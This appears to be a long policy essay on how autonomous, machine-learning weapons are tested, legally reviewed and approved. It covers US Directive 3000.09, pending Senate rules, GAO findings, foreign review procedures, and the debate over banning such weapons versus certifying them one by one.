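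Adoption has sometimes been slower than the strategy suggests. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's AI portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A much larger change was under way on the classified networks, where the Pentagon was fast-tracking a move from Anthropic's Claude to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A targeting tool may look the same to its users after such a move, but evidence of how it behaved with Claude is a poor guide to how it behaves with a different model.

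A Senate bill would give the department more information about the models it already uses. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours. They would also have to report worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it material, and certify every 90 days that their earlier information was still accurate. The reports Kwik wants, however, would have to come from the department's own officers, who see when a targeting tool picks the wrong building.

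## Who approves a weapon: legal review and official sign-off

Test results and accident reports affect whether a weapon is deployed only if an official acts on them. Lawyers assess whether a new weapon would be lawful, and ministers or senior officials decide whether troops get it. Both groups depend on what engineers tell them and often work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

### What Article 36 asks

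Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon fails this review if the state has joined a treaty that bans it, such as the one banning blinding lasers. It also fails if it causes unnecessary suffering or if nobody can direct it at a military target. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so a rifle is not unlawful just because a soldier could murder a prisoner with it.

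More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Few seem to carry out the reviews Article 36 requires, since researchers know of only about 20 states with a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons without disclosing it, or buy them abroad and trust the seller's review. The buyer must still do its own review, because it may have joined different treaties from the seller and may fight in different places. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy.

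States rarely publish their weapon reviews. Additional Protocol I doesn't require them to, no international body checks the reviews, and governments usually keep legal advice confidential. Publication could also expose a weapon's weaknesses. If a review approved a loitering munition except where farm trailers carry long pipes, an enemy who read it would know to park such trailers beside the road. But without publication, outsiders can't distinguish a thorough review from a cursory one. A state could publish its review method and the kinds of evidence it demands without revealing a particular weapon's weaknesses.

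### What the lawyers need from the engineers

A reviewer can learn a good deal about an artillery shell from how far shells land from the aiming point. Whether users can direct the machine-learning munition at military targets depends on its error rates, which change from place to place. In the harvest example, the munitions made one unintended engagement in 901 attacks near the front and ten in 100 further back. A reviewer who saw only the combined figure, 11 in 1,001, would have no reason to treat the two places differently.

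| Legal question | Evidence the reviewer needs | What it might show for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Can users direct it at military targets? | Error rates for each condition, with the number of trials | Very few errors near the front, many among harvest traffic |
| Can users limit where and when it attacks? | The operating envelope, and tests at its edges | It stays in its box unless someone fakes the satellite signal |
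| Will it attack crews who have surrendered? | Trials with surrendering crews | The model scores only "armoured vehicle" |
| Is it still the weapon the lawyers approved? | A history of changes, with old and new versions run on the same cases | Retraining fixed 300 errors and created 200 |

Even with all this evidence, the reviewer has to make a judgement that no engineer can make. The protocol sets no permitted error rate, so it does not establish that one unintended engagement in 100 is lawful and one in ten is unlawful. A reviewer can compare the munition with the artillery or aircraft that would otherwise attack the same tanks, and ask whether users can avoid the places where it performs worst. The phrase "some or all circumstances" lets the lawyers approve a weapon for part of its intended use, and their conditions then become part of the operating envelope.

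Testers also make legal judgements, sometimes without noticing. If they score an attack on a tank whose crew has surrendered as a success, they leave one of the lawyers' questions out of the trial. Lawyers who arrive after the 299 test attacks may find that none involved a surrendering crew, and the army would have to pay for more flights to test that case. Lawyers therefore need to be present when testers write the scoring rules.

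### Two approvals under Directive 3000.09

In the United States, legal review is one step in a longer procedure under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, but not mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The loitering munition would have to go through the whole procedure.

Testers first have to show that the weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test against a scripted enemy that always parks in the open is unlikely to meet that standard. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator, so a munition with a jammed radio link would have to break off.

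The directive sets weaker requirements for the learned component than for the rest of the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering must ensure that the non-AI elements have "concrete, testable requirements", but for the AI must write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, which include reliability and traceability. The under secretary also oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive sets none.

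Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which starts once engineers have a preliminary design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the American armed forces. They verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Refusing approval wastes the least money at this stage because no one has built a production line yet.

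Approval before fielding requires results instead of plans. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the other two officials stay the same. They must see tests under realistic conditions, a completed legal review, and arrangements for detecting changes in the surroundings, the data or how troops use the weapon. They must also see that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but each quick correction makes the earlier test results less relevant.

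Three signatures may amount to fewer than three independent checks. Suppose each official has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw. At least one of them will find it 87.5 per cent of the time if they investigate separately, but none will if they all read the same summary and it leaves out the farm trailers. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, has no vote on approval, though the office evaluates the programmes it oversees and sends a representative to the working group that advises the three officials.

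### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend an occupied base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they fire only at objects. The directive makes similar exceptions for protecting drones and for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment. These exemptions make some sense, since a gun that shoots down rockets over its own base, for example, has a narrow task and an operator who can stop it. Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

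A munition that selects which tanks to attack needs both senior approvals, but the same munition needs neither if an operator selects each tank. The recognition model may make exactly the same mistakes in both cases. The exemption is based on the assumption that the operator will catch enough of them.

A manufacturer might therefore sell the munition as semi-autonomous and add an autonomous mode later in a software update. The directive addresses this by requiring the review for any weapon with both modes and for any ordinary weapon modified to attack autonomously. Commanders need approval to make that change. The rule works only if someone outside the unit finds out about the update.

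Exemptions will matter more as armies buy counter-drone weapons, many of which could qualify as supervised defences. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance on these weapons. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the guidance was meant to reform the Defense Department's lengthy process for buying and fielding them.

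In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The officials who would carry out that review are the ones who may ask for the waiver. The waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon and review its legality. But the senior officials would also have checked that the tests and the legal review were done properly, so a waiver makes it easier to rush both.

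### When a changed weapon needs a new review

The directive requires a modified weapon to go through the senior review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The difference must also be large enough to put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

This rule covers more than new software. Moving the munition from open farmland to a city would change its environment, and an enemy who starts using decoys would change the expected countermeasures, even if the model's weights stayed the same. But the rule would still miss an old fault in an unchanged weapon, as would the rules Kwik criticises.

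But the directive doesn't define "substantially". An engineer could argue that the retrained munition has the same architecture, targets and mission, and so falls within the old approval. A tester could answer that it makes 200 mistakes the old version didn't. The military service that owns the weapon has to raise the question, and the working group advises only when asked. The service therefore has considerable influence over whether its own weapon faces another review.

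Small changes can also add up. Suppose the munition starts with unintended engagements in 0.5 per cent of attacks, and each quarterly update adds 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks substantial, but after twelve updates the rate is 1.7 per cent, well over the certified limit. Reviewers could easily miss this if they compared each version only with the previous one. The directive's wording suggests they should compare it with the version that the senior officials approved, which would reveal the full increase.

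Updates that don't trigger a senior review still need testing to make sure they haven't degraded "critical safety features". The munition's ability to tell tractors from tanks should count as one of these features. If testers apply the phrase only to features like the warhead's safety switch, retraining could make the munition worse at telling tractors from tanks without anyone violating the rule.

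### What is known about its use

In 2019, seven years after issuing the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon of the kind it covers. Designers may also have kept an operator in the loop to avoid the review, in which case the directive affected weapon design even though no weapon went through the review.

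Less is known about the years since then. Bajak (2023) linked decisions on lethal autonomy to Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

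Congress may know more, because laws passed since 2023 require the defense secretary to report to its defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons. The secretary must also explain any change to the directive to them within 30 days and tell them about any waiver issued under it. The committees can then object, but the department doesn't have to wait for their agreement. There is no public record of any approval or refusal, so outsiders can't tell whether the review stops bad weapons.

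### The board that can waive tests

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy gave a Barrier Removal Board the power to waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on its face the board could waive both the directive's testing rules and its senior review, whereas an urgent-need waiver covers only the senior review. American legal reviews also rest largely on department policy.

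The board still can't waive the laws of war, or the statute that requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full production. But a cheap loitering munition might be too small a programme for that statute to apply. It is also unclear whether Congress would be told about the board's waivers. The duty to report covers waivers issued under the directive, and the department could argue that the board's waivers come from a different authority.

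The Pentagon has a problem with delay. Its 79 major weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, according to an audit described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The article also quotes an official who said that problems with weapons testing had "persisted through numerous administrations over the past 35 years". A board that removed duplicate paperwork, or got testers onto a range sooner, could save months at little risk. But if the board waives the test attacks, the department saves two months on the munition and doesn't learn how often the munition attacks tractors.

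The department has also been shrinking the office best placed to object. Hegseth roughly halved the operational test office's staff in 2025, and Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. With a third of the money, the office would probably oversee fewer weapons or rely more on tests run by the services that want to buy them.

Hegseth has meanwhile given more power to organisations whose job is to deliver drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that a July memo created a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to start work by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to ask Congress to let the command buy its own equipment. According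 to the internal memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

One headquarters could then buy a weapon, test it, send it for approval and train the troops who use it. That might shorten the time between an accident report and a repair. It would also leave fewer people in the process whose careers don't depend on fielding the weapon quickly.

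### The rewrite and the Senate's rules

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a rewritten directive as of early December 2026, six months after the president ordered one, so the 2023 version is still the latest public version. A new version could define "substantially" or set a minimum standard of reliability, but could also drop the senior review.

Congress could prevent that by requiring the review by law, which would also put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put such rules into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Arms Control Today, the rules would require weapons to have a way for operators to supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, much like the pooled reports Kwik recommends. The draft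 also endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The committee drew mainly on a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and partly on one by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter than the directive in some ways and looser in others, though the committee's version may differ in detail.

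Approvals under the bill would expire after three years, so even unchanged weapons would need another review. Three years is still a long time if enemy crews need three weeks to find a new countermeasure. The bill would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that every covered weapon works against adaptive adversaries, including weapons it doesn't currently oversee. The office would find that hard to do with a third of the present budget.

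The bill would narrow the senior review. One official, the under secretary for research and engineering, would verify the weapon before development and, after consulting the vice chairman, again before fielding. The under secretary for policy would no longer have a vote. The bill would also exempt more defensive weapons, because it leaves out the directive's condition that they protect an occupied base or a crewed vehicle. Exempt weapons would fall outside the bill's testing rules, so only the department's ordinary policies would require testing.

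One of the bill's exemptions covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors, such as the munition after it loses its radio link. The defense secretary could exempt such a weapon after finding it "safer and more reliable" than approved weapons under continuous supervision. This test resembles Cummings's demand that a weapon outperform people, but it is closer to Wood's proposal because it compares weapons with each other. The secretary would then notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The Supreme Court ruled against similar legislative vetoes in 1983, so a future secretary might ignore an objection and expect to win in court.

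The House committee's much looser version told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left the details to the department. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to keep strong rules in the final bill. The 8 December 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains sections on regional test hubs, deputy directors for the operational test office and an alternative test pathway for some programmes. Congress had not yet enacted the Senate's review rules.

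### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines how the Pentagon supervises its AI projects, which numbered 378 in February. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has the main responsibility for supervising them and is also charged with speeding up adoption. Until August 2025 this officer reported to the deputy secretary of defense. The officer now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would be the main reviewer under the Coons-Reed bill. Because the under secretary also oversees the development of new technology, someone who thought a learned weapon was unsafe might have to raise the concern with the person in charge of developing it.

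The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, including automatic target recognition. Four officials said that their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

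Those answers are worrying, but they don't show how common the problem is. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo that the department doesn't treat as binding. For an autonomous weapon, however, the senior officials must verify monitoring, among other things, before fielding, so they shouldn't approve a project whose leader still doesn't know whether anyone will do it.

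GAO recommended that the department fill the gaps in its responsible-AI workforce and define roles in the forum where officials discuss these issues. The department agreed, but it may not follow through. According to the audit, it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts in its responsible-AI division, and GAO can't order it to. NPR reported that the department hadn't made the changes by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the audit was published. GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that asking the department directly hadn't worked.

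### When a supplier refuses

A supplier can also block a use of its product by refusing to sell it for that purpose. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Arms Control Today calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented and coercive.

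The Pentagon argued that decisions about how the country fights belong to its government. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's managers. Commanders would also find it hard to plan operations with a tool whose maker might object partway through. Officials added that they did not want to use Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, which, if true, means the dispute was mainly about who gets to decide.

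Anthropic argued that current AI models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. This is a claim about the product, and the company that trained the model has better evidence for it than most buyers do. Manufacturers of ordinary machines also often state what their products aren't fit for. Anthropic's refusal to allow this use left the Pentagon free to buy from another company, which it did.

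The value of a supplier's restrictions on use depends on how good the government's own review is. If the department tests its models thoroughly and officials can refuse approval, a supplier's restriction adds little and may block something useful. It matters more if a board can waive the tests. A use can be lawful even if nobody has measured the system's error rate, so "any lawful use" is a weak limit unless testers also have to show that the system works. According to GAO, the January strategy redefined responsible AI to mean, in part, using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This removed suppliers' usage policies as a check, and the department also gave itself the power to waive other checks.

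A company's own restrictions on how its model is used are a poor replacement for public review. The company can't see how soldiers use the model on a classified network, and it may drop the restrictions when it needs the contract. Its competitors may never have had any restrictions.

### Other countries' procedures

In Britain, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence doctrine centre review new weapons and give advice at several points during procurement, so they can raise a problem before the ministry signs the main contract. The ministry published a description of the process in 2016, but it doesn't routinely publish the reviews. Its 2024 rules on AI require its major branches to appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

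Sweden has used a committee to review weapons since the 1970s, with members from law, medicine, the armed forces and weapons engineering. The committee can ask for design changes or limits on use. A mixed committee seems well suited to machine-learning weapons because some members can question the test results and others can consider what they mean in law, though it would need a member who understands machine learning.

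Australia told UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019 that legal review was part of a wider "system of control" that continues through training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. This approach helps with the munition because officers check its operating envelope again before each operation. But each group may assume another has dealt with the model's errors. For example, lawyers may leave the harvest traffic to the commander, and the commander may assume that an approved weapon can handle it.

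NATO leaves legal review to its members. They have joined different treaties, so the same munition could be lawful for one ally and not for another. The alliance has adopted principles for using AI and issues technical standards, such as its airworthiness standard for drones, but neither replaces a national review. An ally that buys the munition from the United States would need the American error rates, broken down by condition, and the history of every update. The seller may regard those as secrets, which would leave the ally's lawyers with only promotional claims to review.

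### Independence, data and the power to refuse

To stop a bad weapon, a reviewer needs independence from the people buying it, evidence of the problem, and the authority to reject it. Current reviewers usually lack at least one of these.

| Reviewer | Independent of the buyer? | Sees the evidence? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British military lawyers | Partly: same ministry, separate from the project team | What the project team provides | They advise, and ministers would have to overrule them |
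| The three senior US officials | Partly: all serve under the defense secretary | Mostly what the weapon's sponsor submits | Yes, unless someone waives the review |
| US operational test office | Largely | Yes, for programmes it oversees | No |
| GAO | Yes | Much of it, usually late | No |
| Congress | Yes | Reports and notifications | Yes, by passing a law or withholding money |
| Supplier | Independent, but wants the sale | Knows the model, seldom its use | Only for its own product |

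The test office comes closest, because it is already independent and has much of the data. Congress could require the office's written agreement before any machine-learning weapon is fielded, whatever the size of the programme. The defense secretary could still overrule the office, as an elected government may have to in a war, but would have to sign the decision and send the reasons to Congress. The signed decision would supply the last detail missing from the munition's certificate, the name of the person who chose to field it despite the testers' objection.

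## Whether case-by-case certification could replace a ban

Giving the American test office a veto would not affect weapons that other countries build. A treaty could bind every state that joined it, and many governments and campaigners want one that bans at least some autonomous weapons, however well they perform in tests. Russia argues that existing law is enough. If that is right, a ban is unnecessary, and each state could test and review its own weapons one at a time.

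### The case for judging each weapon separately

A ban treats precise and imprecise weapons alike. In the harvest example, the same munition made one unintended engagement in 901 attacks near the front and ten in 100 further back. A ban on autonomous attacks would forbid both uses, while a certificate could allow only the first. If the army would otherwise use artillery that hits a civilian vehicle in 3 per cent of attacks, the ban would replace one mistake with about 27 over the same 901 attacks near the front. Russia's delegate made a general version of this argument in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw large advantages in autonomous weapons, including less of the harm that the laws of war try to prevent.

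The best reply comes from Human Rights Watch's 2020 treaty proposal, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, which argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce, and that the stigma they create can influence even states outside the treaty. A journalist who finds the wreck of a banned weapon has evidence of a violation. Finding a certified munition beside a burnt tractor would not show a violation, because the strike could be the one error in a hundred that the certificate permits.

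A ban also has to define what it forbids, and technology may outgrow the definition. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In September 2026 its expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find a target and carry out a lethal attack on it without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required "functionally integrated" components. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the new wording fits much looser networks. One drone may find the target, another confirm it and a third attack, and they may swap roles in the next attack, so it isn't always possible to say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon.

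Certification has the same problem, because someone still has to decide which weapons need a certificate and what counts as part of each weapon. EJIL: Talk! warns that states might have to review sensors and software that aren't weapons, merely because they could feed information to one. That would be a burden, but the reviews would sometimes be useful. For example, if a separate drone estimates the mix of traffic before the munition is launched, errors in that estimate affect how many tractors the munition attacks.

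Existing law has the advantage of applying to every weapon, including those not yet invented. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States argued in 2025 that human control was a new term and not a requirement of the laws of war. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States wanted the talks to set out existing rules in detail instead, with measures to help states follow them.

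But the law forbids certain attacks without specifying how much evidence a state needs before it fields a weapon. Two honest reviewers could read the same 299 test results and disagree about whether the munition is lawful to use behind the front. Austria warned the September meeting about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

The last advantage of certification is that a certificate can cover more or fewer uses as evidence comes in. Cummings thought in 2019 that no learned vision system was good enough for a weapon, and a ban written then would apply just as strictly to a much better system now. But the state with the best evidence usually wants to keep the weapon, so unfavorable evidence may take longer to change a certificate than favorable evidence does.

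### The case against relying on national reviews

Because states rarely publish their reviews, a certificate mainly reassures the government that issued it. The usual remedy is for states to share their methods. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Britain's view that the voluntary exchange of practice was the most valuable part of the group's draft paragraph on legal reviews, because it could build international confidence. Such exchanges would help an inexperienced state do better reviews, but its neighbours still wouldn't know how often a particular munition attacks civilian vehicles such as tractors. Türkiye also wanted limits on sharing. According to a United Nations transcript of the session's last day, it stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require a state to share source code or training data.

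Civil aviation has a safeguard that national weapons reviews lack. Countries certify their own manufacturers' aircraft, as defenders of national reviews can point out, but foreign regulators can refuse to accept them. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the type two days before the FAA did, and EASA carried out its own review before letting it fly again in Europe. Those regulators had power because airlines wanted to use their airports, but a foreign regulator has no such power over an enemy's munitions.

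Competition also gives an advantage to the state that tests least. If two rivals each need two months to run 299 test attacks, one that skips them has the weapon two months earlier, which gives the other a reason to skip its next test. Regan and Davidovic argue that states want to test anyway, but this applies to only some of the tests a certificate needs. An army has a strong reason to check that the munition won't attack its own tanks, and much less reason to pay for 29,956 passes over civilian vehicles in another country.

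A ban is under the same pressure, since a state that secretly breaks it also gains an advantage. But other states can cite the ban against a state that breaks it, while a state that rushes its own tests may not have broken any rule.

The moral objection is different because it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that a weapon that represents people by data such as weight, heat or sound violates their dignity when it kills them. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to letting machines target people on their own, which they called a "moral red line". They had first called for new rules in 2023 (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

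The best answer to the objection that killing by machine violates human dignity is that a person whom a frightened soldier shoots by mistake isn't treated with much dignity either. If a machine would make fewer such mistakes, more civilians would be killed without it. I find this persuasive for bystanders, but it doesn't answer the objection in the case of a soldier whom the machine identifies correctly. Someone who thinks it is wrong to let a sensor reading determine who dies will think so even when the reading is accurate.

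### Which objections a test could answer

Part of the dispute is about facts that testers could establish. Other objections would remain even if every state tested its weapons thoroughly, either because nobody else could trust the results or because the objections do not depend on how the weapons perform in tests.

| Objection | What could answer it | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon mistakes tractors for tanks | Better testing | Enemies who change their tactics |
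| It makes more mistakes with some groups than with others | Better testing, with results for each group | Groups the testers didn't think of |
| It attacks crews who have surrendered | Better testing | Crews who pretend to surrender |
| Every copy could make the same mistake on the same day | Better testing, over many separate days and places | Conditions that have never occurred before |
| The state that wants the weapon also judges the tests | Testing with outside inspection | Finding inspectors whom the state will admit |
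| A rival's certificate may be false | Testing with outside inspection | Weapons that the rival doesn't declare |
| The owner may change the software afterwards | Testing with repeated outside inspection | Changes between visits |
| A machine should not choose which people to kill | No test | |
| Weapons that risk no soldiers make wars easier to start | No test | A more reliable weapon could make this worse |

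The objection that nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistakes doesn't fit easily into the table. Testing can't settle who should answer for an attack, but a law can, and the munition's certificate names an official for that purpose. Naming an official doesn't guarantee that a court would ever punish them.

The last row is a problem for advocates of certification. Worries about losing soldiers or hitting the wrong people give a government reason not to start a war, and better weapons reduce both worries. The munition could pass every test and still make it more likely that someone uses it.

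### When a standard works as a moratorium

A standard that no weapon can meet has the same effect as a temporary ban. Suppose a treaty required 95 per cent confidence that a weapon would cause at most one unintended engagement in 10,000 attacks. Testing the munition to that standard would take more than 16 years, so no army could field it even though the treaty formally permitted it. Cummings's requirement that weapons outperform people had much the same effect in 2019.

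A weak certification standard permits the use of unreliable weapons. If a government required only ten test attacks without an error, a munition that attacked the wrong target one time in ten would still pass 35 per cent of the time. If its maker could take the test three times, the chance of passing at least once would be 72 per cent. The certificate could then do harm, because a commander who would have hesitated to use an untested munition near a village may trust one that has passed.

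Both governments could truthfully announce that they certify every autonomous weapon before use. To tell their policies apart, one needs to know the error limit each sets, the number of trials it requires and who can waive those requirements.

A strict standard also differs from a ban in how the restriction can end. A state can get out of a ban only by persuading other states to amend the treaty or by publicly leaving it. Under a standard, a munition can be approved because engineers improved it, but also because testers agreed to count simulated attacks or an official granted a waiver, and only the improvement makes civilians safer. People who object to machines choosing human targets have little reason to accept a strict standard in place of a ban, because it would eventually permit what they oppose.

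### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, takes this approach. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war. It also prohibits their use when their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

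Existing law already forbids most of what this first tier covers, so a state that thinks existing law is sufficient could accept the prohibitions without giving up any weapons.

The ICRC (2026) would add prohibitions with more effect. It wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the others to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, while a farm lorry becomes one only when soldiers use it. The munition could probably comply with both limits because it targets armoured vehicles, even though an attack may kill the crew. The second limit would also rule out attacks on lorries, which no camera can classify reliably when they look the same carrying grain or soldiers.

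Human Rights Watch's 2020 proposal would ban weapons that by their nature attack without meaningful human control, including complex systems whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable or inexplicable. It would also ban weapons that use sensor data to target people, and would require states to keep meaningful human control over all other weapons that select and engage targets.

Where the munition would fall under that rule, or under the December draft's clause on effects that users can't anticipate, depends partly on whether its users can predict what it will do. Finding that out requires testing. Under a treaty with such a clause, certification would therefore determine which weapons are banned, and a government that tested carelessly could place its own weapon in the permitted tier. The Red Cross's ban on targeting people is less vulnerable to careless testing, because a reviewer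 can apply it by checking what the weapon looks for, without measuring how often it identifies targets correctly.

Still, the answer can change with the software. Engineers could retrain the munition's model to recognise people instead of tanks, and the aircraft and warhead would look the same from outside.

### What past treaties show about checking

States have often agreed to ban a weapon without agreeing on how to detect cheating. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors had confirmed by 2023 the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared, but international investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Inspection worked much better for weapons that governments admitted having than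 for those they hid.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 relies largely on members' own annual reports, which campaigners compare with other evidence. It is also the closest precedent for a rule about human control. Human Rights Watch explains that the treaty bans anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier chooses to detonate by remote control. A victim-activated mine usually has a pressure plate or tripwire that an inspector can see. In a machine-learning munition, the equivalent difference may be one software setting.

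A 1995 CCW protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. Human Rights Watch cites it to show that states can ban a new weapon without harming civilian technology, since eye surgeons still use lasers. The protocol is weaker evidence that states would comply with a ban on machine-learning weapons, because armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers did, whereas a drone that needs no radio link solves a problem that both sides in Ukraine face every day.

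Inspectors could check part of the munition's software by taking a digital fingerprint of the model's weights in each of a random sample of munitions and comparing it with the fingerprint of the tested version. If one munition in 20 carried different weights, a sample of 59 would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They could also choose the vehicles for a trial and watch the owner's crews fly the munition against them, which would test the error rate without revealing the weights. Neither method would stop the owner from loading new software after the inspectors left, and a rival who watched the trial might learn how to fool the munition.

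Investigators can also collect evidence after an attack, as Ukrainians did from the Russian drone's wreckage. Recognition software found in the wreckage may help show what a weapon could do, but not whether an operator approved the strike. A ban on attacks without human approval would therefore be about as hard to verify as a certificate. A ban on weapons that recognise people would be somewhat easier to verify, because the wreckage might contain a model trained to recognise them.

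### What the draft text says about testing

The December 2025 draft lists what states should do before deploying weapons and throughout the weapons' lives. States should review whether the weapons are lawful, and review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how the weapons identify, select and attack targets. They should test the weapons, including through "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also train operators and reduce unintended bias, including bias in the data.

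All of these are recommendations, because the section says "should". Elsewhere the draft uses "must", for example when it says states must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The draft sets no error rate, confidence level or minimum number of trials, and doesn't call for an independent tester, so a manufacturer could follow the testing paragraph with ten test attacks and a good simulator.

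Under the section, states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, asked the experts to delete those words because it wanted the measures to become the basis for legal rules.

Under the draft's clause on real-time learning, which is also a recommendation, states should ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The munition's parameters are its box, its time limit and its type of target, and its frozen model can't change any of them. A munition that learned in flight would be harder to classify, because it might keep "armoured vehicle" as its target but gradually start to score tractors as armoured vehicles. The draft doesn't make clear whether that counts as modifying the parameters,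 and the word "significantly" makes it easier for a manufacturer to argue that it doesn't. By September the draft included assurances that only a human could change the target and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

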